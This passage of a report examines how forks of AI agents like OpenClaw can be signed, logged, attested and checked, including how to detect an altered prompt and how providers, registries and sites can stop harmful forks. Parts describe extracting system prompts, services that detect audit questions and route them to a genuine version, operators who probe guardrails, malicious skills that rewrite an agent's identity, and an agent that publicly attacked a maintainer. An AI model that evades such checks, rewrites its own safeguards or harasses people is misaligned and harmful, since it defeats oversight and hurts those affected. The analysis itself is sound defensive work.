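A signature is also only as reliable as the person or account behind it. On 31 March 2026, the day of the Claude Code leak, an attacker used the lead maintainer's npm account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library. The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland argues that a build record wouldn't have helped, because the attacker was acting as the maintainer.

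That is a little too pessimistic. Someone with a stolen npm account can upload a package directly, but the upload may lack the build record that the project's usual workflow leaves. Since November 2025, the installation tool pnpm has had an optional setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro tested the setting against past attacks and found three problems:

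- Only 17.5% of attacked packages had earlier evidence, so the rule had nothing to compare in the other cases.
- The rule flagged 17 malicious releases in the reconstructed attacks, but the attackers had enough access to get 15 of them past it by adding evidence.
- It blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, and 14 of those failures came from one genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

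Refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, presumably because other people usually found them quickly. An agent's operator can adopt this rule without any cryptography, but it will also delay urgent security fixes by a day.

Finally, the operator of a fork can switch checking off, since the check is code like any other. A signature protects operators who want to know what they are installing. It does nothing for someone who receives a message from the agent and never sees its files. (Proving what a remote machine is running requires a different technique.)

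### Files that change after release

Files can change between approval and use. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recommends that a user's trust apply only to the exact hash of the skill they installed, so that a changed version needs approval again. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) describes a research system called SIGIL. When an agent loads a skill, SIGIL checks that it matches the version reviewers approved. SIGIL also keeps a public record of each reviewer's vote.

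These checks suit skills, which can stay the same for months. An agent's own files are harder to check. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, and the first edit makes the check fail. Memory files change all the time. A strict check on the whole workspace would fail constantly, and operators would soon turn it off.

One solution is to leave the changing files out. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a certificate containing a hash of the agent's list of skills, including their versions and the hashes of their code. The rule is:

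allow access only if hash(current skills) = hash(skills in the certificate)

Adding a skill blocks the agent's access, but adding a memory has no effect. The certificate also names the model, sensibly, since the same identity file can produce different behavior on different models. But it doesn't cover memory, which Tallam's experiment suggested is a major source of drift, so an agent could change a great deal while its certificate stayed valid.

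#### Signing the base and logging the edits

Another solution is to sign the starting version and log later edits. Suppose a user installs Dana's original Heron, and then the user and the agent each edit SOUL.md once.

| Entry | Hash before | Hash after | Edited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93fa | 51bc | Operator |
| 2 | 51bc | e7d0 | Agent |

A reviewer can start from the version Dana signed and follow the entries to the current file. If that file's hash isn't e7d0, someone edited it without logging the change. If someone removes entry 1, entry 2 no longer connects to Dana's version. Removing the last entry and restoring the earlier file would leave no visible gap, so the operator also needs to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else. Maruseac raised a similar problem with a proposed OpenSSF format that would put each signature on its own line, because somebody could delete a line.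 The hashes show only that the text changed, so the operator must also save the old versions to see what changed.

Who writes the log matters most, because an agent that controls it can record its own edit as the operator's. The harness or a separate program should therefore write the entries and hold the signing key.

Git, which OpenClaw can use to track workspace files, already does much of this, because each saved version includes the hash of the one before. But anyone can put any author name on an unsigned version, and an agent with full access to the folder can rewrite the history. The operator can make the history much safer by regularly copying it to a place the agent can't write to.

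An edit log doesn't stop bad edits, but it has an advantage over telling agents to guard their own files, which also blocked most useful updates when researchers tried it. The log could also link each change to the conversation that led to it. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), an early draft, proposes a standard format for recording such conversations.

### Recording where a fork came from

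Eli's signature doesn't show that his agent came from Heron. He could add a signed statement giving the name and hash of the version he copied. If Dana later found a fault in that version, people could search for the forks likely to contain it. This would help because forks often miss repairs, as Gao and colleagues found with copied skills.

OpenSSF plans similar statements for models, such as one recording that model B is a compressed version of model A. Maruseac described feeding them into GUAC, a tool that maps dependencies between pieces of software, so that a developer who withdrew a dataset could list every model trained on it. In July the group was still discussing the file format.

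*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) makes a proposal more specific to agents. It defines a lineage as a signed sequence of releases. A derived agent may inherit skills, prompts and tests, but it gets a new identity and new keys, and it never inherits its parent's passwords, private conversations or signing keys. If it inherited the signing keys, a signature couldn't distinguish it from its parent.

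Yang also allows an agent to have two parents, A and B, and limits its starting permissions:

permissions of child ⊆ permissions of A ∩ permissions of B ∩ permissions the owner approved

For example, if agent A can use email and a calendar, agent B can use email and a command line, and the owner approves email and a calendar, the new agent starts with email at most. This stops someone from collecting permissions by combining agents. Yang presents all of this as a design and hasn't built it.

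Another proposal, which Sharif submitted as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, would have developers sign a record at every stage, from training data to output, with each record pointing to the one before. Existing formats for listing an AI system's components let developers name a model's ancestors but provide no cryptographic way to check the claim.

ClawHub's *Skillsign* describes a small, working community tool that signs skill folders and keeps a chain of signers, which it calls an isnād, the Islamic term for the list of people who handed down a report. ClawHub's own scan marks the tool as suspicious and recommends a review before use, so it is not an established standard.

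Even with better software, a forker's lineage record proves only what the forker claims. Dana's release is public, so Eli can copy its hash into his statement even if his agent contains almost nothing of hers. The statement proves that he claims Heron as a parent, but not that the claim is true or that Dana approves. Dana could countersign forks she had reviewed, but OpenClaw's maintainers could never do this for tens of thousands of forks. A forker with something to hide will leave the parent out. The records should still help ordinary forkers, who have good reason to want news of repairs.

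### Withdrawing a bad version

Dana's signature on version 1.0 remains valid after she discovers that its permission check is broken, so she needs a separate way to tell people to stop using that version.

One way is to withdraw the certificate behind the signature. The malicious axios release got into the workflow that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps. Adventures in Nodeland reports that OpenAI had to replace its certificates for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and Atlas, and that older versions of the apps would stop working after 8 May. Withdrawing a certificate also disables older versions that have nothing wrong with them. It can work on a Mac because the operating system checks certificates itself, but there may be no such check on an agent that someone downloads from GitHub and runs from a command line.

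A signed denylist would be more precise. The maintainer or registry would publish a signed, dated list of the hashes of bad releases, and the harness would check it before starting an agent. The date matters because an attacker could otherwise keep supplying an old list. The developers also have to decide what the harness does when it can't fetch the list. If it starts the agent anyway, an attacker can bypass the check by blocking the download, but if it doesn't, a server failure could stop every agent that depends on the list.

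Denylists of hashes work poorly against hostile forkers. Eli could add one space to SOUL.md and get a hash that isn't on the list. Listing his signing identity would also catch his later releases, until he opened another account. The lists work much better for honest operators who don't know their version is faulty.

Nobody appears to have built a signed denylist that different harnesses share, but some of the parts exist. ClawHub refuses to install releases it has judged malicious, although users can override its warnings about merely risky ones. It also lists agentverif, a tool that can sign a skill and later revoke the signature. The security company Prompt Security signs the checksums of its own tools, according to its *Hermes Attestation Guardian*. It also offers a related package that watches a feed of security warnings and asks for approval before acting on a malicious skill. Yang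 proposes a registry of the last known good version, which an operator could restore, but this is only a design.

A shared denylist would also give its keeper considerable power. A mistake as broad as Anthropic's copyright notice could stop agents on people's own computers. Operators would reasonably want published reasons, a way to appeal and an override, although malicious operators would use the override too.

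## How can an outsider check which version is running?

Dana's signature on Heron 1.0 doesn't help people who use the agent online and never see its files. If Eli offers Heron as an online service, his customers have only his word that he kept the line about asking before posting in public. Even when a company publishes its prompts, the service may be running on different ones, as happened with Grok in July 2025.

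### The Grok mismatch

Simon Willison first blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on the published line about politically incorrect claims. On 12 July, after experiments that included removing parts of the instructions, xAI blamed three other lines: a statement that Grok wasn't afraid to offend politically correct people, and instructions to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human.

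Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, reported that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. He later updated the post twice about whether the prompt of a more expensive version of Grok was being hidden, but he did not withdraw this finding.

The mismatch may not have been deliberate. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler' on a bad update*, xAI traced the trouble to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and afterwards removed some "deprecated code". This suggests that old instructions came back into use without anyone checking them against the repository. Willison recommended that xAI update the repository automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That would catch honest mistakes, but outsiders would still have to trust xAI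 to connect the repository to the real service.

### Text and settings outside the published files

A published prompt can be accurate but still be only part of what the model receives. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, without supplying a system prompt. The model gave the right date, which it could only have got from text that OpenAI had added. When he supplied a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it still gave the date, now in French, so his prompt hadn't replaced OpenAI's. Another user recovered what appeared to be the hidden text, which also set a default level of detail for answers.

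This affects agents as well as chatbots. An operator who runs OpenClaw on such a model could publish every file in the workspace and still leave out instructions they have never seen.

A company can also control how published code behaves from its own servers. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) reports that xAI used a server setting to stop Grok Build from uploading users' folders, and could in theory reverse this without updating the program on anyone's computer. The risk is presumably greatest for copies built before xAI disabled an upload function in the code itself. Someone who reads only the source code can't see the current server setting.

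### Asking the agent for its prompt

The easiest check is to ask the agent for its prompt. *Just Ask* (2026) reports recovering a prompt from Grok 4.1 Fast this way, and it scored 0.89 out of 1 for similarity of meaning with the one xAI had published. That is good evidence that the published prompt was broadly genuine. But a similarity score is a poor way to check a fork, because two copies of SOUL.md that differ by one deleted line would also be very similar.

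Refusals are hard to interpret too. Grok 4 Heavy told a user that it couldn't show its prompt and agreed that it had instructions not to. But Willison later noted that the web page might have failed to display the prompt's formatting tags. Another user got Heavy to produce a prompt, but it might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which Heavy could have found through a web search.

### Attestation

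Attestation gives stronger evidence because the proof comes from hardware that the operator can't easily tamper with. Some processors can seal off an area of a computer so that other software on the machine, including the operating system, can't read or change what runs there. Engineers call this a trusted execution environment. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe how a user can check a program running inside one:

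1. The operator loads the program into the sealed area, and the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
2. The user sends a request, and the program produces a response.
3. The program asks the hardware for a report containing the measurement and a second hash, which covers the request and the response.
4. The hardware platform signs the report with a key that the operator can't reach. The certificate for that key leads back to a company such as Intel or Amazon.
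5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with the one for the published release, and checks the second hash against the messages they sent and received.

In short:

report = signature over [hash(program), hash(request, response)]

Without the second hash, Eli could run the genuine Heron just to collect a report, then answer customers with his fork. The hash prevents this by tying each report to one exchange, but it doesn't protect a customer who never asks for a report.

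The user also needs to know which measurement to expect. They can build the program from the published source and measure it themselves, but only if the build is reproducible. Otherwise they have to trust someone else's measurement. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is only as reliable as the sealed hardware, the vendor's signing system and the list of approved measurements, which has to be up to date.

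#### A trial with OpenClaw

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw agents that answer messages on Telegram. They wanted to prove that an agent's replies had passed through a particular guardrail, a program that checks requests and responses for harmful or false content. They put the guardrail and the code connecting it to the agent inside a sealed area on Amazon's cloud. A user could ask for proof in the chat.

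They then tried to get past the user's check by changing a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a random byte of the report in 100, and the agent's response in another 100. The check detected every attempt.

The guardrail and the agent's responses took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary machine. Producing a report added about 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 0.005 seconds. The server cost about $138 a month instead of $7.50, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because the sealed area needs a machine with more memory. A company with paying customers could probably afford it, but many hobbyists wouldn't bother.

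Jin and colleagues stress that a valid report doesn't show that the agent is safe. One guardrail they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test. Because the guardrail's code has to be public, a dishonest operator can practise getting harmful answers past it, then present a genuine proof that it ran.

#### What the measurement leaves out

Jin and colleagues left the agent out of the measurement because many developers want to keep their prompts private. Their system therefore proves that a guardrail ran, but not which identity file the agent had.

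To let outsiders check a fork, a developer could put the published prompt and identity file inside the measured program. Suppose Eli claims to run Dana's Heron unchanged. The table shows which changes a customer would notice, depending on when the harness loads SOUL.md.

| Change | SOUL.md inside the measured program | SOUL.md loaded afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Eli removes a permission check from the harness | Noticed | Noticed |
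| Eli deletes a line from SOUL.md | Noticed | Missed |
| The agent saves a memory that it may post freely | Missed | Missed |
| The provider alters the model behind the same name | Missed | Missed |

The last row applies to most agents because they send their model calls to an outside company. An outsider can tell from the measured code which service the agent contacts, but not what that company does with the request. An operator who runs an open-weight model can let outsiders check the model too. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), some hardware can measure a whole virtual machine, including the harness and the model's weights.

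Memory is harder to check because it is supposed to change. The measured harness could in principle hash the current SOUL.md and memory files before each response and add those hashes to the report. A customer could then see that a file had changed since last week, but not what it now contained. This would work best alongside a signed log of edits.

Another approach is to check what the agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system for agents on supercomputers that attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits set by its authorised job. Depending on its actions, an agent could pass with a changed memory or fail with the right files. This may be more useful than a matching hash to a customer who cares mainly about conduct, but somebody first has to specify which actions the job allows.

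### Statistical tests of an agent's outputs

If the operator refuses to provide attestation, an outsider can still send questions to the service and compare its answers with those of a version they trust.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for checking companies that resell access to models. A dishonest reseller could charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. The test asks the model five simple questions, each requiring a choice from a short list, such as numbers, letters or colours. Each model tends to pick some options more often than others, and this pattern differs between models.

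The tester asks the trusted service each question 1,000 times and keeps the results for later use. They then ask the suspect service each question 50 times, making 250 requests. For each question, they compare the two sets of answers with a standard measure:

χ² = sum of (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

The expected counts are those the tester would see if both services had the same preferences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trusted service chooses the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 replies and the suspect service chooses it in 15 of 50. The expected count for the suspect service is then about 29. χ² is about 17.7, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 30,000 tries.

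The tester ends up with five such probabilities, p₁ to p₅, and combines them:

T = average of tan[π(½ − pᵢ)]

combined p = ½ − arctan(T) ÷ π

This method gives most weight to the questions that show a clear difference. If four questions show no clear difference (p = 0.5) and the fifth gives p = 0.001, the combined p is about 0.005. The test flags the service if the combined p is 0.05 or less.

Miao and colleagues tried every pairing of 16 models. For the four models they studied more closely, the test was right over 99.5% of the time with 250 requests. But 15 of the 16 cases in each average were substitutions, so the average could be this high even if the test wrongly flagged an honest service up to 8% of the time. Even at the intended false-alarm rate of 5%, someone who tested weekly would get two or three false alarms a year.

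The test cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. Testing an agent would cost more, because the harness sends the identity files with every question, but it would still be cheap compared with attestation. OpenClaw limits these files to 60,000 characters, or roughly 15,000 tokens, so 250 requests to Claude Sonnet 5.5 could cost about $7.50 before any discount for repeated text.

#### How much does a small edit matter?

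Miao and colleagues also kept the model the same and changed its prompt or settings in up to 26 ways. They ran 100 tests for each combination and counted how often the service still passed.

- **Minor changes**, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter limit on answers, often went unnoticed with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which passed at least 69% of the time. Some of them led to frequent flags on the other three models.
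- **Moderate changes**, such as an instruction to answer in lower case, almost always led to a flag on DeepSeek Flash, which passed 0% to 1% of the time. Results for Claude varied widely.
- **Large changes**, such as a new persona or a long added text, led to a flag every time on GPT-6 Sol. Yet Claude and DeepSeek each passed every time under some of them.

These flags would be false alarms to someone checking a reseller's model, but useful to someone checking a fork for a changed prompt. A flag still doesn't reveal whether the operator changed the prompt, the model or a setting, and a changed prompt could still pass. None of the changes removed a safety rule, and there is little reason to expect that removing one such as "Ask before posting anything in public" would affect which number a model names as its favourite.

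A better test for Eli's fork would present situations in which that line matters, such as a request that could lead to a public post. Even this might not work. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared two prompts for an agent that helps people reflect. Only one included an instruction to challenge users, but the agent challenged them at the same rate under both, so counting challenges could not have distinguished the prompts. A missing line matters less, though, if it had no effect on the model's behavior.

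The tester also needs a version to compare with. Because Dana's files are public, anyone can run them on the same model and record the answers. The comparison is less reliable if the service has private memories or if the published files omit part of the prompt. Claude's chat service, for example, could differ from a copy built on its published prompt solely because of such an omission.

#### Watching a service over time

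An outsider with no trusted version can compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from request to request, so the researchers compared averages. They shuffled the old and new results together many times to see how often chance alone produced a gap as large as the one they observed.

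Researchers checked 189 services every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They contacted four of the companies; two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The method would cost about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to models, supplied the probabilities it needs.

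A follow-up method needs only the model's answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for inputs on which a model is almost exactly undecided between two words, because a tiny change to the model will then tip it towards one of them. If the tester asks n times, the chance that an unchanged model gives the same word every time is:

2 × (½)ⁿ

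That is 25% for three requests and 0.2% for ten. The researchers made three requests for each input but combined five inputs, which reduces false alarms. Given one altered model and one unaltered model, the method rated the altered one as more suspicious about 90% of the time. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes in eight of 53 commercial services. The public log of Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

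In controlled tests, both teams changed the models' weights but not their prompts, so it isn't clear how small a prompt edit either method could detect. Neither method can identify the cause of a change. They would be most useful as cheap checks for deciding when to run a fuller test.

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method aimed more directly at altered prompts. The method has a model write many short texts, such as fictional reviews, and compares features like emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. An added instruction might make all the reviews slightly more positive, which a reader would miss in any single review but a comparison of hundreds might reveal.

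#### Looking for a copied prompt

Dana might instead want to know whether a stranger's service uses her prompt at all. *PromptCOS* (2025) describes a way to plant a hidden mark in a prompt before releasing it. The prompt's author adjusts it so that a particular question produces a particular answer, then asks the suspect service that question. If the answer is close enough, the author concludes that the service copied the prompt. This could help Dana find unacknowledged forks, but the mark might well survive if Eli deleted a safety line, so finding it wouldn't show that he had kept her rules.

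#### Services that recognise the test

A service that recognises test questions can send them to the genuine version and everything else to the fork. Questions like "choose a number" are easy to spot if they arrive 50 times in a row. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test designed to use prompts that look like ordinary traffic, but the tester must run a trusted copy of the model locally, which rules out closed models. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a trusted auditor who holds secret test material and judges only the answers users can see.

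A service might also use the fork for only some customers. If the service doesn't single out the test questions, Miao and colleagues can estimate the share of requests that go to a substitute model. In their simulations where half the requests went to the substitute, the typical error was about six percentage points with 250 requests and three with 1,000. They haven't yet tried this on live services.

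### Identifiers for running agents

Someone who receives a strange message from an agent may care more about who runs the agent than which version it is. An identifier can link the agent to a responsible person or company. In the simplest form, an operator signs a short file that names the agent, its version and a contact, and the agent presents the file to anyone who asks. An impostor could copy the file, so the agent also has to prove that it holds a matching private key.

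Several existing systems can supply such keys and credentials, some of which expire quickly so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. But *Who Governs the Machine?* points out that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model on a tampered-with machine. Eli could therefore claim in his file to be running Heron 1.0 while running his fork.

Combining an identifier with attestation makes that claim much harder to fake. The hardware can keep the agent's private key in the sealed area and let only the measured program use it. A message signed with that key then links the operator's identity to a particular version. *AI Identity* (2026) describes one such system, CrossGuard, which ties each agent's identity to its sealed environment and lets agents on hardware from different makers check one another. Two agents could use it before exchanging private data, without a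 person comparing hashes.

Identifiers also raise a privacy problem. An operator may have good reasons not to attach their name to every message, especially if the agent works on something personal or political. A registry could keep the name private and reveal it only after a serious complaint, but operators would then have to trust the registry, and its records would attract thieves.

The table compares the methods.

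| Method | What it can show | Who can use it | Must the operator cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the prompt | Roughly what the prompt contains | Anyone who can message the agent | No |
| Attestation | Which measured program produced a response | Anyone with the published release who trusts the hardware maker | Yes |
| Comparing outputs with a trusted version | That the service behaves differently, but not why | Anyone who can query both | No |
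| Monitoring over time | That something changed after a certain date | Anyone who can query the service regularly | No |
| Planted mark | That a service probably uses a particular prompt | The prompt's author | No, but the author must plant the mark first |
| Identifier | Who vouches for the agent, and which version they claim it is | Anyone who trusts the issuer | Yes |

A stranger can't insist on attestation the way a large customer can before signing a contract. When the agent MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh, its anonymous operator had no reason to prove anything. Shambaugh could have questioned it on GitHub, but he would have had no published version to compare its answers with until the operator released the agent's SOUL.md six days later.

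## Who can stop a harmful fork, and who answers for it in law?

Shambaugh could refuse MJ Rathbun's code, but he couldn't switch the agent off. Even an agent on someone's own computer usually depends on other people's services for its model, its code and skills, and the websites where it acts. The people who run these services can refuse to deal with a harmful fork, but each of them sees only part of what it does.

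### The model's provider

A provider sees more of a hosted agent than any other outsider. It receives the agent's text files and conversation with each request, so it could notice instructions in a SOUL.md file to harass people. But it doesn't see the harness's code. If a forker deletes the approval step, the model writes the same tool calls and gets the same kind of results, so the provider can't easily tell whether a person approved the action.

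Providers look for misuse. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that its automated checks or investigators had identified as breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further cases up to August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and influence operations. These are only the cases the company caught, so they don't show how many it missed.

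A ban is also less effective when the account belongs to someone else. Anthropic found criminals using API keys stolen from its customers. These keys are codes that let a program use a paid account, so the customer is billed and the activity looks like the customer's own. One campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys.

#### Limits on outside harnesses

In 2026 two providers restricted whole groups of people for using an outside harness. In February Google cut off users who ran OpenClaw through Antigravity, its coding product. Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind said a surge in this use had badly degraded the service for other customers, according to VentureBeat. Some users said they had lost their entire Google accounts, but Google said it had cut off only their access to Antigravity.

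PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that on 27 February Google restored access for everyone it had restricted. But it kept the rule and named OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code as prohibited tools. Anyone running Gemini in an outside coding agent is supposed to use an API key.

Anthropic changed course several times. From 4 April, subscribers could no longer use their plan's allowance in OpenClaw, which The Next Web (2026) said could raise their costs by up to 50 times. In May, the company announced a separate monthly credit for outside harnesses, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026), but it put the credit on hold on 15 June. Use through third-party apps still counts towards subscription limits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*.

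Anthropic doesn't let outside developers offer a Claude login in their own apps or route requests through their users' plans, and it may enforce this without notice. It also forbids companies that build Claude Code into their products from modifying the program. The safest way to run a fork on Claude is with an API key.

Google acted because of the load on its service, and Axios links Anthropic's limits to a shortage of computing power. Neither company was trying to separate careful forks from dangerous ones. Forks lost access whether or not they had safeguards, and could return with an API key. Still, the episodes show that a provider can identify the users of a particular harness and cut them off quickly. A provider could block a release with a known security fault in the same way, although a forker could try to disguise the program.

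#### Switching to another model

An operator who loses one provider can often switch to another by changing a setting. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Qwen among the providers OpenClaw can use, and notes that the agent can choose between them by performance, cost or availability. Competing providers also welcome customers who switch. While Anthropic was tightening its limits in May, OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free Codex use.

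Using several providers at once also hides the overall pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages of their work. Each company may then see only a harmless-looking part. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between providers, so even a provider that looked closely might not have seen the whole dispute.

An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has no account that a model provider could suspend. The developer who released the weights can't see the requests or take the model back. If the operator rents the hardware, the cloud company could shut the machine down, but it usually sees less of the agent's work than a model provider does.

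### The code host

GitHub can see a public fork's code, and often the exact change that removed a safeguard, but not who is running the fork or what it does. GitHub matters a great deal because it hosts most public skills. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills for *Context Matters* and found that the registries mostly help people find material stored on GitHub.

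GitHub can remove a repository. In 2026 it disabled thousands on copyright grounds after the Claude Code leak, including many innocent forks. But OpenClaw's maintainers have no copyright complaint against a forker who deletes the approval step and keeps the MIT notice. The fork also isn't malware just because it acts without asking, since plenty of ordinary programs do that. GitHub would need another reason to remove it, such as evidence that the forker is using the repository to attack people.

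Registries that point to GitHub are also exposed when a repository is abandoned, because a stranger may be able to register its name again. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven such repositories. Registries still linked to them for 121 skills, one of which had 2,032 downloads. A stranger could have replaced those skills with malicious ones without breaking into anything, so the researchers kept the names reserved. ClawHub is less exposed because it stores its own copies.

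### The registry

A registry can inspect a skill before listing it and remove it later. ClawHub started without automated scanning. After a wave of malicious uploads, OpenClaw's maintainers arranged for VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, to scan published skills and rescan them daily, according to *SoK* (2026).

ClawHub now uses a language model to classify skills, based on results from VirusTotal and two other scanners and on information about each skill's origin. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes one skill that ClawHub classed as malicious because it openly promoted ways to get around CAPTCHAs and other bot detection. The skill might never have harmed the person who installed it, but it would have harmed the websites it visited, so ClawHub was protecting people who had never used the registry.

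#### How many skills are malicious?

The answer depends heavily on what the researchers counted. Koc and colleagues used ClawHub's automated verdicts and also cite an earlier audit by the security company Koi Research. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran suspicious skills in sealed environments with fake passwords, then reviewed by hand those that misbehaved. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned seven registries and confirmed 400 of the 620 skills its tool flagged. The last two rows come from studies that Holzbauer and colleagues cite. They count security flaws, many of which may be honest mistakes.

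| Where the skills came from | Skills examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub, Koi Research's first audit | 2,857 | 341 malicious (11.9%) |
| skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 confirmed malicious (0.16%) |
| Seven registries | About 150,000 | 400 confirmed malicious (0.27%) |
| ClawHub, 31 May 2026 | 67,453 | 206 malicious (0.3%) and 25,504 suspicious (37.8%) |
| skills.rest and skillsmp.com, an earlier study | 31,132 | 26.1% with a vulnerability |
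| ClawHub and skills.sh | 3,984 | 13.4% with a critical flaw |

Koi's figure is high because attackers flooded a young registry in a campaign known as ClawHavoc. Koi later raised its count to 824 as the registry grew. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, gives 1,184 for the same campaign but doesn't say how many skills were checked. Later snapshots look cleaner partly because registries remove the malicious skills they find. Outside such campaigns, the careful counts suggest that fewer than one skill in 200 is malicious, though they miss attacks that their methods can't detect.

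A few attackers account for much of the total. Liu and colleagues traced 54.1% of their 157 cases to a single attacker. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them, which is the clearest evidence that removal can work. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and also found that most came from a few large campaigns. Two of the skills redefined what the agent was and what it was for, so an attacker can change an agent's identity without editing its SOUL.md.

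Removing one listing may not stop an attacker for long. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 confirmed malicious skills on ClawHub and describes attackers republishing the same skill under new names and accounts. A registry therefore also needs to look for copies and related accounts. It can't delete a skill that someone has already saved in a private folder.

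#### How far do the scanners agree?

Scanners often disagree about which skills to flag. In the data that Koc and colleagues published, at least one of three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, but 81.9% of these were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 were flagged by all three.

Some disagreement is expected because the scanners check for different things. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawHub judged malicious, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which checks for risky instructions and excessive permissions, flagged 6.8%. Of the skills judged suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector 75.3%. In about a quarter of the malicious cases, no scanner flagged the skill, and the verdict was based on other information, such as the skill's origin. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were studying their own organisations' tools. They say the published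 verdicts are automated and shouldn't be treated as confirmed. People had separately verified some of the malicious skills, but the published data leaves out their labels.

*After the Party* reports a small human check of the scanners. Two reviewers judged 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results, and the researchers weighted the answers to represent a pool of 276. Of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, ClawHub's language-model scanner had caught 61%, VirusTotal had caught 25%, and a scanner that searches for known patterns in code and text had caught 22%. The reviewers also flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. They were looking for any serious concern, so those skills weren't necessarily malicious.

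Scanners also raise many false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five of them on 27,111 skills from the registry skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, but all five agreed on only 33. The researchers then took 2,887 cases that two tools had flagged and used a language model to check whether each skill fitted the project around it. Only 15 still looked suspicious. The check cost about a cent per skill, so a registry could afford it.

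That method is good at finding skills disguised as something else. It would probably fail to flag a skill that openly tells the agent to stop asking for confirmation, if its project advertised the same thing. The scanners that Sanko and Tian tested also did badly at finding instructions that loosen oversight.

Scanners vary widely in how many malicious skills they miss. On *MalSkillBench*'s collection of real and generated attacks, one scanner missed 3,602 malicious skills and another missed 64, but the second also wrongly flagged 937 harmless skills. Running a scanner doesn't make a registry safe. *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three registries that already ran security checks or claimed to.

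A registry could have people review 206 skills rated malicious, but probably not 25,504 rated suspicious. It could start with the suspicious skills that have many users or can run commands. It can't rely on ordinary users to review skills, since 77.86% of those on ClawHub in June had no stars and no comments.

### The sites where the agent acts

A website's operators can see what an agent does there and don't need to know which model or fork is behind it. When the matplotlib maintainers turned down MJ Rathbun's code in February 2026, they only had to apply their own rule that a person must take responsibility for each contribution. Operators can also limit how often new accounts post, or close an account that harasses people. Sites are therefore a useful last defence against a fork that runs on an open-weight model.

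They control only their own pages, however, so the maintainers couldn't remove the attack on Shambaugh from the agent's blog. A banned operator can also return. Anthropic describes criminals who used paid CAPTCHA-solving services and automated identity checks to open large numbers of accounts.

### European Union law

Three EU laws, introduced at different times, cover software like this. All are much more lenient toward a hobbyist who gives code away than toward a company that sells it.

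#### The AI Act

Article 2(12) of the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption doesn't cover prohibited practices, high-risk systems or systems with transparency duties under Article 50. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants and assessing people's credit. A general personal assistant isn't high-risk just because it can delete files.

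The Act places most duties on a system's "provider", which here means whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Under Article 25, a forker can become the provider in three situations:

- They put their own name on an existing high-risk system.
- They substantially modify a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
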